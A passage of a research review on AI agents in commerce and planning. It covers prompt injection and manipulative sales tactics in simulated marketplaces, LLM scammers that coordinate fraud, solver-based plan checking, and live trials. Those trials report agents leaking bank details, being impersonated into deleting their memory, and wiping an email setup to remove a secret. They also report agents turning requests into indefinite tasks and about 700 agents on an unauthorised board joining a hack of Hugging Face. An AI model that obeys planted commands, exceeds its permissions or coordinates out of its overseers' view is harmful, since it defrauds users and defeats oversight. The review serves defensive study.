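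Agents that guard against prompt injection can also reject honest information. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play both seller and buyer in a scam where the buyer pays for a delivery that never comes. Meta's Muse sometimes dropped the seller's role and warned the buyer about the scam. In 35 conversations, the buyer, also Muse, suspected that such a warning was an injection. One buyer concluded that its own instructions outranked the warning and later paid.

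### A market of buying and selling agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customer agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, ask questions and pay for an order, while business agents answer and make offers. A purchase has value to the customer only if it includes every requested item and amenity, and the customer's benefit is that value minus the price.

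The researchers then added manipulative text to some business descriptions: false awards, invented customer numbers and reviews, scare stories about competitors, or injected commands in a mild and an urgent version. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several, and the injected commands often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business.

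Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored the false awards and reviews, but in the restaurant market the urgent command raised average payments to the manipulative business to 1.6 out of 3. A model that ignores most false claims can still obey a command, so a builder has to test for both.

All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%) when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the mildest case. If real agents behave this way, a fraudulent seller with an automated reply could beat an honest hotel whose staff answer an hour later.

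When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. A seller could exploit this by flooding a platform with near-identical listings, though the researchers did not test that.

### Steering with true information

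A platform can also mislead an agent without stating anything false. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces for shopping, lodging, food delivery and other services. Each of the 52 tasks has exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. The agent attempts each task on a neutral version of the site and on a version with eight common sales techniques. These include sponsored placement, scarcity notices and drip pricing, where a necessary cost appears only late in the purchase. Both versions offer the same products at the same prices, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it pays.

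Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs on the neutral sites and 17.3% on the others. With GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, sponsored placement alone lowered the rate on the shopping tasks from 100% to 63.3%, and drip pricing alone lowered it to 83.3%. Trust signals such as ratings and badges lowered it by at most 10 points.

Placement affected what the agents bought as well as what they saw. In one experiment, they opened the page of an inferior product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, the agents opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Studies cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) also found that manipulative page designs steer agents more readily than they steer people.

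CAVEAT gives the best evidence on whether resistance has improved, because several generations of OpenAI models attempted the same shopping tasks:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Best product bought despite steering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Low or none | About 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 90.0% |

The improvement is large, but it depends on catalogue size. The shopping tasks in the table have about 70 products each. In a catalogue of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the best product in 90% of runs on the neutral site and in none of 50 runs on the steering site. In all 50 of those steering-site runs, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results.

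Resisting steering also seems to be a different skill from resisting fraud. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version, never bought the best product on the steering site, but it resisted fraud best among the six models in ScamWorld, the test with rebuilt scam websites. However, it ran at low reasoning effort in CAVEAT and medium effort in ScamWorld. ScamWorld included no older models, so it cannot show whether resistance to fraud has improved.

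Li and colleagues reduced the steering by changing the program around the model. The program now records the user's criteria before the agent starts browsing and gives the agent a tool to check, before buying, whether it has searched enough and settled the important facts. In the large catalogue, these changes raised success from 0% to 80% (12 of 15 runs). The agent succeeded in only 2 of 15 runs when the same advice was written into its instructions instead, and in 10 of 15 with the checking tool alone.

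A travel planner could use such a check to notice a cleaning fee or a better hotel on page four, but reading more of the same marketplace would probably help less against a fraudulent listing.

### Hidden commands in teams of agents

Each buyer in the marketplace tests has a single agent, but in *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested teams of four agents with 300 hostile cases from education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The cases cover six types of attack. Some alter the user's request, some place commands in the data that agents retrieve, and some turn one or more team members against the others. The ten models tested are now old, and the best known are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

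The table shows how often a command hidden in retrieved data made a team carry out the harmful action. The averages come from the study's detailed results for three ways of organising the agents.

| Organisation | Closed models | Open models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator assigns each step | 15.6% | 39.2% | 27.4% |
| Agents choose who goes next | 42.4% | 61.2% | 51.8% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 37.6% | 75.2% | 56.4% |

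Teams with an orchestrator did best, but they refused in only about 4% of runs. The language model judging the runs gave another 69% a label meaning that the agents intended to complete the task but failed, so the teams may look safe partly because they are incompetent. If so, a more capable team could be more dangerous unless it also refused more often.

Requests that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded in about 80% of runs under all three arrangements. Xie and colleagues likewise found that official-sounding claims spread easily between agents. The main results of TAMAS do not include a single-agent baseline on the same cases, so they do not show whether dividing the work among agents makes hidden commands more effective.

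### Scammers that work together

Fraud on a platform often involves several accounts. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 scammers, all played by language models. Their benchmark covers 28 kinds of fraud, including fake investments, jobs, prizes and charities. Scammers post publicly, win a user's trust in private messages and then ask for money. The researchers measure the share of users who lose money and the share of private conversations that end in a payment.

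With DeepSeek-R1 as the scammers, the share of users who lost money rose from 17% when the scammers could not coordinate in private to 41% when they could, and the share of conversations ending in a payment rose from 35% to 60%. DeepSeek-R1's scammers often approached the same person, and 41% of users heard privately from at least two of them, compared with 6% with DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek-R1's scammers also exploited the platform's ranking. They wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 from GPT-4o's scammers, and this activity kept moving their posts back up in other users' feeds. A planner that treats prominence as a sign of quality would be relying on prominence the scammers had created.

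Ren and colleagues tested three defences against scammers run on DeepSeek-V3:

| Defence | Users who lost money | Private conversations ending in payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and in private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitor that removes suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All users report fraud and warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

The researchers conclude from the rise to 50% that scammers can adapt to warnings. The rise is weak evidence, because 45.8% would correspond to 11 payments in 24 conversations, and one conversation matters in a sample that small. The drop from 15% to 10% is also uncertain, since elsewhere in the paper the share of users who lose money to DeepSeek-V3 without any defence ranges from 11% to 18%.

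The other two defences had effects too large to explain this way. The monitor read only public activity and caught about three quarters of the scammers without removing any honest user. Sharing information worked almost as well when only half the users took part.

In most of the tests, an older model, Qwen-2.5-32B, played the ordinary users. When DeepSeek-V3 played them instead, the share who lost money to its scammers fell from 11% to 1%. This agrees with CAVEAT's finding that stronger models are harder to mislead, although the benchmark's strongest scammers never faced the DeepSeek-V3 users.

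### What simulated sellers leave out

A simulated buyer's behavior depends partly on its instructions. Squire gave the buyers four personalities, and three of them paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller kept to its role. The fourth, a guarded buyer, paid in 21%. The guarded buyer's instructions said that a phone number or a full name would persuade it, so the experiment shows which sellers would invent one, not how a real buyer's agent would respond. The same model played both buyer and seller, so a high payment rate can reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer.

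Unlike these simulated sellers, real fraudsters can test many versions of a listing on a popular agent, keep the one that works and reuse it against every traveller with the same planner. The market built by Bansal and colleagues is static, so its sellers never learn from earlier sales. But real fraudsters also face obstacles that the simulations omit, such as account checks and the difficulty of moving stolen money. As with WandaPlan, the results therefore do not show how often a traveller's planner would meet such fraud.

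Squire's most transferable result may be the cost. Generating both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per successful payment, compared with an advance fee of $35 or $70. Fraudsters no longer need to pay people to hold such conversations.

### What platforms can do

**Verified identity.** A buyer cannot rely on an identity that a seller states in a chat. Kimi K3, playing the seller, invented a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer and received payment in all 16. An identity checked by the platform should be harder to fake, but Squire did not test one. Even a checked identity would only make the seller traceable, which may not be enough to recover the money.

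Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed records of what the user wants, what is in the cart and which payment the user authorises. According to *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), the signatures prevent changes after approval but do not constrain how the agent reaches its decision. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about a later version, 0.2. If a false listing leads a planner to choose a fake flat, AP2 will still protect the payment to the fraudster. A signature on the listing itself would prove who published it, but not that the flat exists.

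*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a similar Mastercard system that proves afterwards what a user authorised. The proof can help a traveller in a dispute, but it does not stop the payment.

A payment limit caps the loss from one mistake, and a list of approved payees could stop some payments altogether. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that the AP2 specification does not enforce restrictions on payees. But smaller payments can make a buyer less careful. The instructions for Squire's cautious buyer listed a split payment as one acceptable reassurance. That buyer paid in 92% of conversations, almost always after the seller offered to take half in advance.

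Paying nothing until delivery protected the buyer completely. When the guarded buyer insisted on these terms, the sellers run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each agreed in 26 to 30 of 30 conversations. A real fraudster would refuse, and a planner that then walks away loses nothing. For hotels, the equivalent is paying for the room on arrival.

**Verified reviews.** A platform can limit reviews to people who completed a booking, but the evidence on how much this would help is mixed. In WandaPlan, a few coordinated comments overturned most choices. In ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues removed fabricated reviews, seals and team pages from scam sites, and deception rose by 5 points. The rise could be due to chance, or the agents may have used the fakes to recognize scams, since some of these signals appeared only on scam sites. Neither study tested reviews with a verified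 origin.

External lists of known scams are incomplete. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that Google Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days. Agents also rarely look for more evidence, even on the site itself. After the warning sign had appeared, the agent opened a page with terms, reviews or contact details in only 13 of 492 runs in which a scam succeeded.

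A platform could instead check sellers' claims itself, as *Toolflation* (2026) recommends for software tools. In the paper, seller agents told only to compete exaggerated what their tools could do. With one model, the claims became so inflated that buyers ended up choosing by position in the list. A marketplace can automatically test whether a tool behaves as claimed before listing it, but to check a listing for a flat in Oslo, somebody would have to visit the address.

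## Plans checked by simulators and formal verifiers

An external verifier is a program outside the language models that checks their plans. A very simple one can add up prices and compare arrival times with departure times, while solvers and simulators can check harder conditions. Language models used as inspectors tend to miss errors they would have made themselves, a weakness that a program doing arithmetic does not have. However, no program can confirm from a listing that a flat in Oslo exists.

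### Language models propose, checkers decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models should suggest plans and that sound external checkers, which they call critics, should accept or reject them. A critic is sound if every plan it accepts really meets the conditions it checks. Their LLM-Modulo framework works as a loop:

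1. The language model reads the request and writes a candidate plan.
2. It converts the plan into whatever format each critic needs, such as a timetable.
3. Hard critics check correctness, including timing and resources. Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, judge style and preferences.
4. A controller collects the objections and returns them to the model as a new prompt.
5. The model revises the plan, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts it or the rounds run out.

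A critic can simply reject a plan, point out one error, list all the errors or suggest a repair. People stay out of this loop because repeated prompting takes too much of their time and they may unknowingly steer the model to the answer. Instead, experts help write the critics' rules once for each kind of task, and users clarify each request at the start.

In the tests that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for standard planning puzzles could run without errors and reach the goal. Self-criticism made GPT-4 worse at colouring graphs, because it failed to recognise its own correct solutions and replaced them. With an external checker, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds on block-stacking puzzles and to 70% on delivery puzzles. Success was only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, because the model rarely proposed a plausible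 plan. Even there, every plan the system returned was valid under the checker's rules. A weak model therefore mostly wastes the user's time, since the system returns no plan instead of a wrong one.

The claim that language models cannot plan is now less convincing than the proposal to check their plans with external verifiers. The evidence for the claim comes from GPT-4 and other models of its time, and the theoretical argument is that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. Later models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they plan much better. But a model that plans 95% of trips correctly still needs a check that catches the other 5% before it pays for them.

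### A trip in three rounds

Suppose the traveller to Oslo has €1,200 for flights and three hotel nights and wants at least 60 minutes to change planes. The choice is between two flights and two hotels. Two critics check the total cost and the connection time.

| Round | Flights | Hotel | Total | Connection | Objection returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €260, via Frankfurt | €930 | €1,190 | 40 minutes | Connection 20 minutes too short |
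| 2 | €340, via Copenhagen | €930 | €1,270 | 95 minutes | Total €70 over budget |
| 3 | €340, via Copenhagen | €840 | €1,180 | 95 minutes | None |

In the second round, the model fixed the connection but exceeded the budget. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of planners that work step by step, since each revision addresses a local problem without accounting for the whole plan.

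A formal solver handles all the conditions at once. In this example, it would find that only one of the four combinations meets both the budget and the connection-time requirement. If the budget were €1,150, the solver could prove that no plan exists and report that the two conditions conflict. The loop would run until it reached its round limit, and the traveller would not know whether to raise the budget or ask again.

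### TravelPlanner and formal solvers

TravelPlanner, a 2024 test of planning trips within the United States, shows how much such checks help when the data are accurate. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) describes the test's two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints, such as a budget or a room that accepts pets, come from the user. Commonsense constraints apply to every trip, such as visiting cities in a logical order and not repeating a restaurant.

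According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the best early strategies with GPT-3.5-Turbo produced a fully correct plan for only 0.7% of requests, and up to ten rounds with critics raised this about sixfold. The main difficulty was meeting all the constraints at once. Given all the necessary data, GPT-4 met 80% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 17% of its plans met all of them.

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a solver to do the planning. A language model turns the request into a list of steps and then into code. The code looks up flights and hotels and passes the conditions to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The table gives their reported final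 pass rates. They ran the solver on 180 requests.

| Method | Language model | Plans meeting every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Model gathers the data, then plans | GPT-4 | 0.6% |
| Model plans with all data supplied | GPT-4 | 4.4% |
| Model plans with all data supplied | o1-preview | 10.0% |
| LLM-Modulo | GPT-4-Turbo | 20% |
| LLM-Modulo | o1-preview | 65% |
| Solver | Mistral Large | 66.7% |
| Solver | GPT-4 | 93.3% |
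| Solver | Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% |

On a further 1,000 requests, the solver with Claude 3 Opus reached 93.9%. The solver does far better than GPT-4 alone, but the researchers had to write three worked examples covering TravelPlanner's constraints. When another model paraphrased those instructions, the solver's score with GPT-4 fell to 86.7%.

Some delivered plans were wrong despite the solver. With Claude 3 Opus, the system delivered plans for 954 of the 1,000 requests, and 939 of those plans met every constraint. The other 15 were silent failures. A sound solver satisfies whatever conditions it receives, so the language model's code probably left out a condition or stated it wrongly. With Mistral Large, 3% of the delivered plans were wrong on the same requests, and almost 8% were wrong on the smaller set.

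Hao and colleagues also tested 51 impossible requests in two sets. The solver identified the conflicting conditions, and the language model proposed changes to simulated users, most of whom refused to give up one particular thing. Within 20 rounds, the system found an acceptable plan for 82% of the requests in one set and 92% in the other. Without the solver, it found one for 25% of the requests in each set, but it had only one attempt, so the comparison overstates the solver's contribution.

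Any plan that LLM-Modulo's critics accept meets the conditions they check, but the loop is not guaranteed to find such a plan. *TRIP-PAL* (2024), another system that combines language models with automated planners, objects more broadly that LLM-Modulo cannot guarantee that a travel plan meets all the constraints. Given enough time and correct conditions, a solver can guarantee both that it will find a plan, if one exists, and that the plan will meet those conditions. Hao and colleagues' solver exceeded its 30-minute limit on only 1.3% of requests.

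### Where travel planning stands in 2026

Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that a solver would catch. In *TREK*, the best agent, GPT-5.6, fully planned fewer than half of the solvable trips. Of its plans, 94.9% contained no invented details and 86.3% were physically executable. It also correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible requests. But only 50.7% of its plans met all of the traveller's explicit and implicit needs. These results are not comparable with TravelPlanner's because the tasks and scoring differ.

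A solver can enforce an explicit need, such as a city the traveller named, but someone has to infer an implicit need and state it before a solver can use it. *TravelEval* (2026) found that GPT-5 was only marginally better than GPT-4o, and only on some measures, but that giving an agent tools helped it resolve conflicts between constraints.

### Cars, insulin pumps and household devices

*Guardian Angels in the Wild* (2026) applies the idea to plans that can injure people. Its 200 scenarios cover autonomous vehicles, automated insulin delivery, homes with several devices, and meetings. In each one, the language model writes a complete plan in a structured format, and a deterministic simulator checks it for safety and feasibility before any device acts. If the plan is unsafe, the model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. If these fail, the system switches to a fail-safe procedure.

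Leading models did well on the easy and medium scenarios and much worse on the hard ones, which involved several devices. A language model that graded the plans agreed with people on the easy tasks but consistently overrated plans for the hard, safety-critical ones. If a builder used that grader instead of the simulator, its ratings would be least reliable for the plans that could do the most harm.

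Two related studies help to show what the check itself contributes. Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Personalized open world plan generation for safety-critical human centered autonomous systems*, planned the use of an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and infuses insulin. Before a meal, the patient takes an extra dose equal to

C / R − B,

where C is the carbohydrate in grams, R is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, and B is the insulin still active from earlier doses. For 40 grams, a ratio of 15 and one active unit, the dose is 1.67 units. A plan that ignores the active unit gives 2.67 units, or 60% too much, and glucose may fall dangerously low.

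One system estimates a patient's response to insulin from recorded data, then simulates the whole plan on a virtual patient with the same response. The language model alone did poorly at producing safe plans. With feedback from the simulator, the system found a safe plan within two rounds in 93 of 102 scenarios. In the other nine, it shut off automatic control, which prevents the unsafe plan from being carried out but leaves the patient to manage the insulin by hand.

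In *VerAct* (2026), Nguyen found that performance fell by 41% when language models verified their own actions, mostly because the models confused times or made arithmetic errors. When agents instead used a symbolic verifier, which applies written rules, they succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and never violated a constraint. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) reports a similar result for household robots, which took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of goal conditions after an average of 1.1 corrections.

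A verifier that blocks every violation of its rules produces a violation rate of zero by design. The success rates of roughly 80% are more informative because they show that the agents could still complete most of their tasks under the rules.

### Medical teams that check themselves

Simulators cannot determine what a medical scan shows, so medical systems often rely on discussion among agents in roles such as radiologist and surgeon. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, tested whether this discussion works as a check. They ran six systems on six sets of questions about medical texts or images, using four language models for each type of question, which gave 144 combinations and 14,400 cases.

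The teams were more accurate than the same model working alone in some settings, but often less accurate where the single model was already strong. To find out why, the researchers developed a list of ten failures from 3,600 logs produced with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. An automated auditor then checked for these failures at fixed points in every case without changing the discussion. The table gives the main results as shares of the cases in which the auditor checked for each failure.

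| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats its first view without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent in a specialist role gives no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| The final answer follows a role's authority instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| The team changes its answer between rounds on the same evidence | 18.5% |
| An agent states an observation that the source does not support | 16.6% |
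| The team merges incompatible arguments into one answer | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

These rates are approximate. Medical experts reviewed 200 cases in which the auditor had reported a failure and disagreed with it in 48, so about a quarter of its findings may be false alarms. It missed a failure in only six of the 200 cases it had passed. Repetition occurs in almost every case, right or wrong, so it cannot explain why some teams fail.

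In one pathology question, an agent chose the correct answer but mistook the label on a specimen for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this false description, and the team unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted the first agent's answer as a success, although it was based on something that was not in the picture.

Agents also sometimes agreed on an answer for conflicting reasons. On one cancer question, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A clinician who sees only the final answer would mistake the agreement for three independent confirmations.

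Reliance on authority rose from 35% in the first round of combining views to 69% in the third, and neglected contradictions rose from 3% to 70%. These increases may partly be a selection effect, since cases that reach a third round are probably harder or more disputed.

Discussion sometimes helped. In a case about placing breathing tubes in patients aboard a helicopter, a reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts may be too few to dismiss two misplaced tubes. That reviewer went back to the evidence, while most only restated what earlier agents had written. The audit used exam-style questions and did not include agents that order tests or search records, so it does not show how such teams would affect real patients.

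### Financial teams

The evidence from finance is thinner. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) had agents debate how to divide a portfolio in simulated markets and scored the quality of their reasoning. Diverse opinions improved some financial measures. But long, unconstrained debates could lower returns because the agents drifted into agreement, even when their reasoning received the highest possible score.

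Agents in these markets could make poor decisions even when their reasoning looked excellent, whereas agents in the medical audit could reach an acceptable answer through poor reasoning. Market returns are a noisier standard than a medical answer key because they depend partly on luck. Still, the result is a reason to doubt any check that grades only how well an argument reads.

In larger trading teams, a mistake can spread to more agents. *POIROT* (2026) describes TradingAgents, a system of twelve agents in four layers. Analysts collect market data and news, researchers argue for and against an investment, a third group debates the risk, and the last layer decides and trades. Faults can pass from layer to layer. For example, if the news analyst accepts a false headline, researchers on both sides may base their arguments on it.

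The damage can also spread beyond one firm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) warns that agents that sell on one fake headline could start a crash, as automated news readers did after a false tweet from the Associated Press's account. It also cites a Financial Stability Board warning that shared models and data sources can make many institutions act alike. A program that rejects trades over a set limit would still approve a sale within that limit, even if the headline that prompted the sale was false.

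### What a verifier cannot check

The same problem arises in the trip to Oslo if the choices include a forged hotel at €60 a night. With that hotel and the Copenhagen flights, the trip costs €520 and has a 95-minute connection, so it passes both checks. A solver told to minimise the cost would choose the forgery every time. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their system takes all its information from a database and cannot distinguish incorrect or unsafe entries from good ones, so it could produce a risky plan that satisfies every constraint.

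Simulators have the same limit. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), the monitors of a simulated mission read only a model of the environment. If a route is open in the model but blocked in reality, the monitors will approve it. Data can also go out of date between the check and the payment. The travel test *Trip+* (2026) uses fixed reference data for hotels and flights, and explicitly does not guarantee live availability or safety.

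Verification also depends on correctly written conditions, which are easy to get wrong. Banerjee and Gupta define a safe insulin plan as one under which glucose is below 70 mg/dl for less than 4% of the day, which allows up to about 58 minutes. But their formal condition requires glucose to stay above 70 at all times. This error makes the check stricter than their definition, but an error in the other direction would let the verifier approve harmful plans.

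*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds weaknesses at every stage. The specification may be wrong, the formal model may be inaccurate, and a system that blocks individual actions that are unsafe may still allow a task that is unsafe as a whole. For example, a travel planner limited to €1,200 per payment could still book two hotels for the same nights at €700 each.

### The defenders' replies

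Kambhampati and colleagues compare a critic's approval to the practice in NASA mission planning, where each specialist certifies only that there is "no objection" from his or her own perspective. They do not claim that approval makes a plan good in every respect. The verifier in *SAGE* (2026) stopped 206 robot commands whose preconditions were not met, such as a command to place an object in a closed container. Its developers likewise present *SAGE* as a safety layer, not a universal improvement in accuracy.

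They also reply that the rules need to be written only once for each domain, and that language models can help. In their travel study, the model listed the kinds of critic the task needed, under light human supervision, and wrote working code for several of them. This reply is strong where people can review the rules and test them on old trips, because reviewing a few dozen rules is much easier than reviewing every future plan. It is weaker where the same model writes both the plan and the rules without review, since it may omit the same condition from both.

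Stale data is partly an engineering problem. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant whose checker compares each proposed action with live tool results and a simulation of the action's effects. A language model reviews uncertain findings, but it can only confirm or discard them. A travel planner could likewise recheck the price, dates and cancellation terms just before it pays.

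The best defence against forged data is to turn the hidden assumption into an explicit condition. A builder could require that the hotel appear in a business register before the planner may pay. The forged hotel would then fail the check unless the fraudster had also got a false record into the register. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) develops this idea for agents with a limited budget for checking the premises of an action. Its method can calculate the best policy for a given list of premises, but it cannot certify that the list is complete. If nobody lists "this hotel exists" as a premise, the planner will never check it.

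## Evidence from live trials, incidents and human supervision

Live trials can expose assumptions that nobody thought to list. A benchmark usually gives an agent one task and a prepared set of data, whereas an agent in live use keeps real accounts for weeks and meets people and agents its builder did not plan for, some of whom want to mislead it. Long operation also causes problems. When Anthropic let an agent run a small shop, the agent had to keep notes on its balance and cash flow because the shop's full history would have exceeded its context window.

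### Six agents with real accounts

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents for two weeks in early 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to use, mislead and try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run commands, keep files between conversations and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6, though both models now have successors.

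Every agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Most of the tests examined what an agent would do for people other than its owner. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of the agents' actions, so the trial shows less about unsupervised operation than its length suggests.

Several failures arose because the accounts were real. One researcher sent the agent Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after repeated pressure, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the email software, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A test that checked only Ash's own computer would have counted the deletion as a success.

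Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the social security number in one of its owner's emails. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the social security number and bank details.

Ash also failed to recognize an impersonator in a new conversation after detecting him in an earlier one. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash compared the fixed user IDs and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it had no record of that exchange, accepted the name as proof of identity, and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. A travel planner with the same weakness could trust a dishonest host in a new chat after rejecting him in an earlier one.

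### False facts and goals spread differently

In one exchange in the trial, an agent called Mira caught a mistake by another agent, Doug. Doug had learned to download research papers, and the researchers asked him to teach Mira. He wrongly assumed that her computer had the same software as his, and the download command he gave her did not work there. Mira noticed that the downloaded file was only 1.9 kilobytes, opened it and found a page asking visitors to prove they were human. The two then tried other methods until one worked. Doug's assumption spread no further because Mira could test it immediately.

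An instruction is harder to test. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, agents were supposed to make other agents shut down, and Ash tried to do this by sending a manipulative email to an agent called Flux. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

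Shapira and colleagues report that Ash then shared the link with Jarvis without being asked. This could have given the attacker control of a second agent, but they do not report that Jarvis obeyed the linked rules.

After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner claimed that an invented man was planning to harm people, and told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and recipients began asking about the message within minutes.

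Goals can also spread on a much larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

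False facts and adopted goals need different defences. An agent that receives a false price can compare it with the seller's page, and a program that tracks claims can send it back. An agent that adopts another's goal may have all its facts right, which leaves a fact-checker nothing to correct. Adding agents may make matters worse, because each one that joins works towards the goal instead of questioning it. The builder therefore has to limit what the agents can do and whom they can contact.

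### A conversation that lasted nine days

The longest exchange in the trial began when a researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days. In that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. More worrying, the agents turned a casual request into a permanent task and set themselves new work that no owner had asked for. The researchers had staged the loop after an earlier incident in which an owner shut Flux down because two agents seemed unable to stop talking. It later emerged that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

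Another incident could not have happened to an agent working alone. Flux read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash described the mistake correctly but did not step in. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

### Agents that resisted

The agents also resisted several attacks. One researcher tried to make an agent publish a fake system notice containing encoded instructions for any other agent that read it. The agent decoded the text, recognised an attempt to extract data and refused. It refused again when the same instructions came in an image, and it rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags. Jarvis, which had given away the bank details, refused to change the account number in the stored email, although it had access to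 the files.

Contact between agents sometimes helped. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. The two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, the same kind that carried the attacker's document in Ash's case. Doug used it to warn Mira that the researcher was following the same pattern with both of them, and Mira agreed to stop.

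Two agents can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. The agents Doug and Mira received an email that claimed to be from their real owner and said an impostor had taken over his Discord account. They correctly disbelieved it, but they relied on a confirmation from that same Discord account, which an impostor would also have given. Each then treated the other's agreement as support, although this was weak evidence because both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. They also rejected every other proof of identity, which would have locked out a genuine owner whose account had been stolen.

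One refusal is weak evidence that an agent will refuse the next attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded through a new channel. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

### A shop agent and its supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is one of the few live trials of whether a second agent can stop such mistakes. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop for Anthropic's employees. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods at a loss. In the second phase, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools and a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved or denied Claudius's requests to treat customers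 leniently.

| Concession to customers | Change after the supervisor arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Anthropic does not give the amounts, so the net effect on profit is unclear. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests, but that was only about one in nine. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite the supervisor.

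Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic reports that they shared many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Researchers had set up Ash and Flux to keep talking, but nobody had done so with Cash and Claudius.

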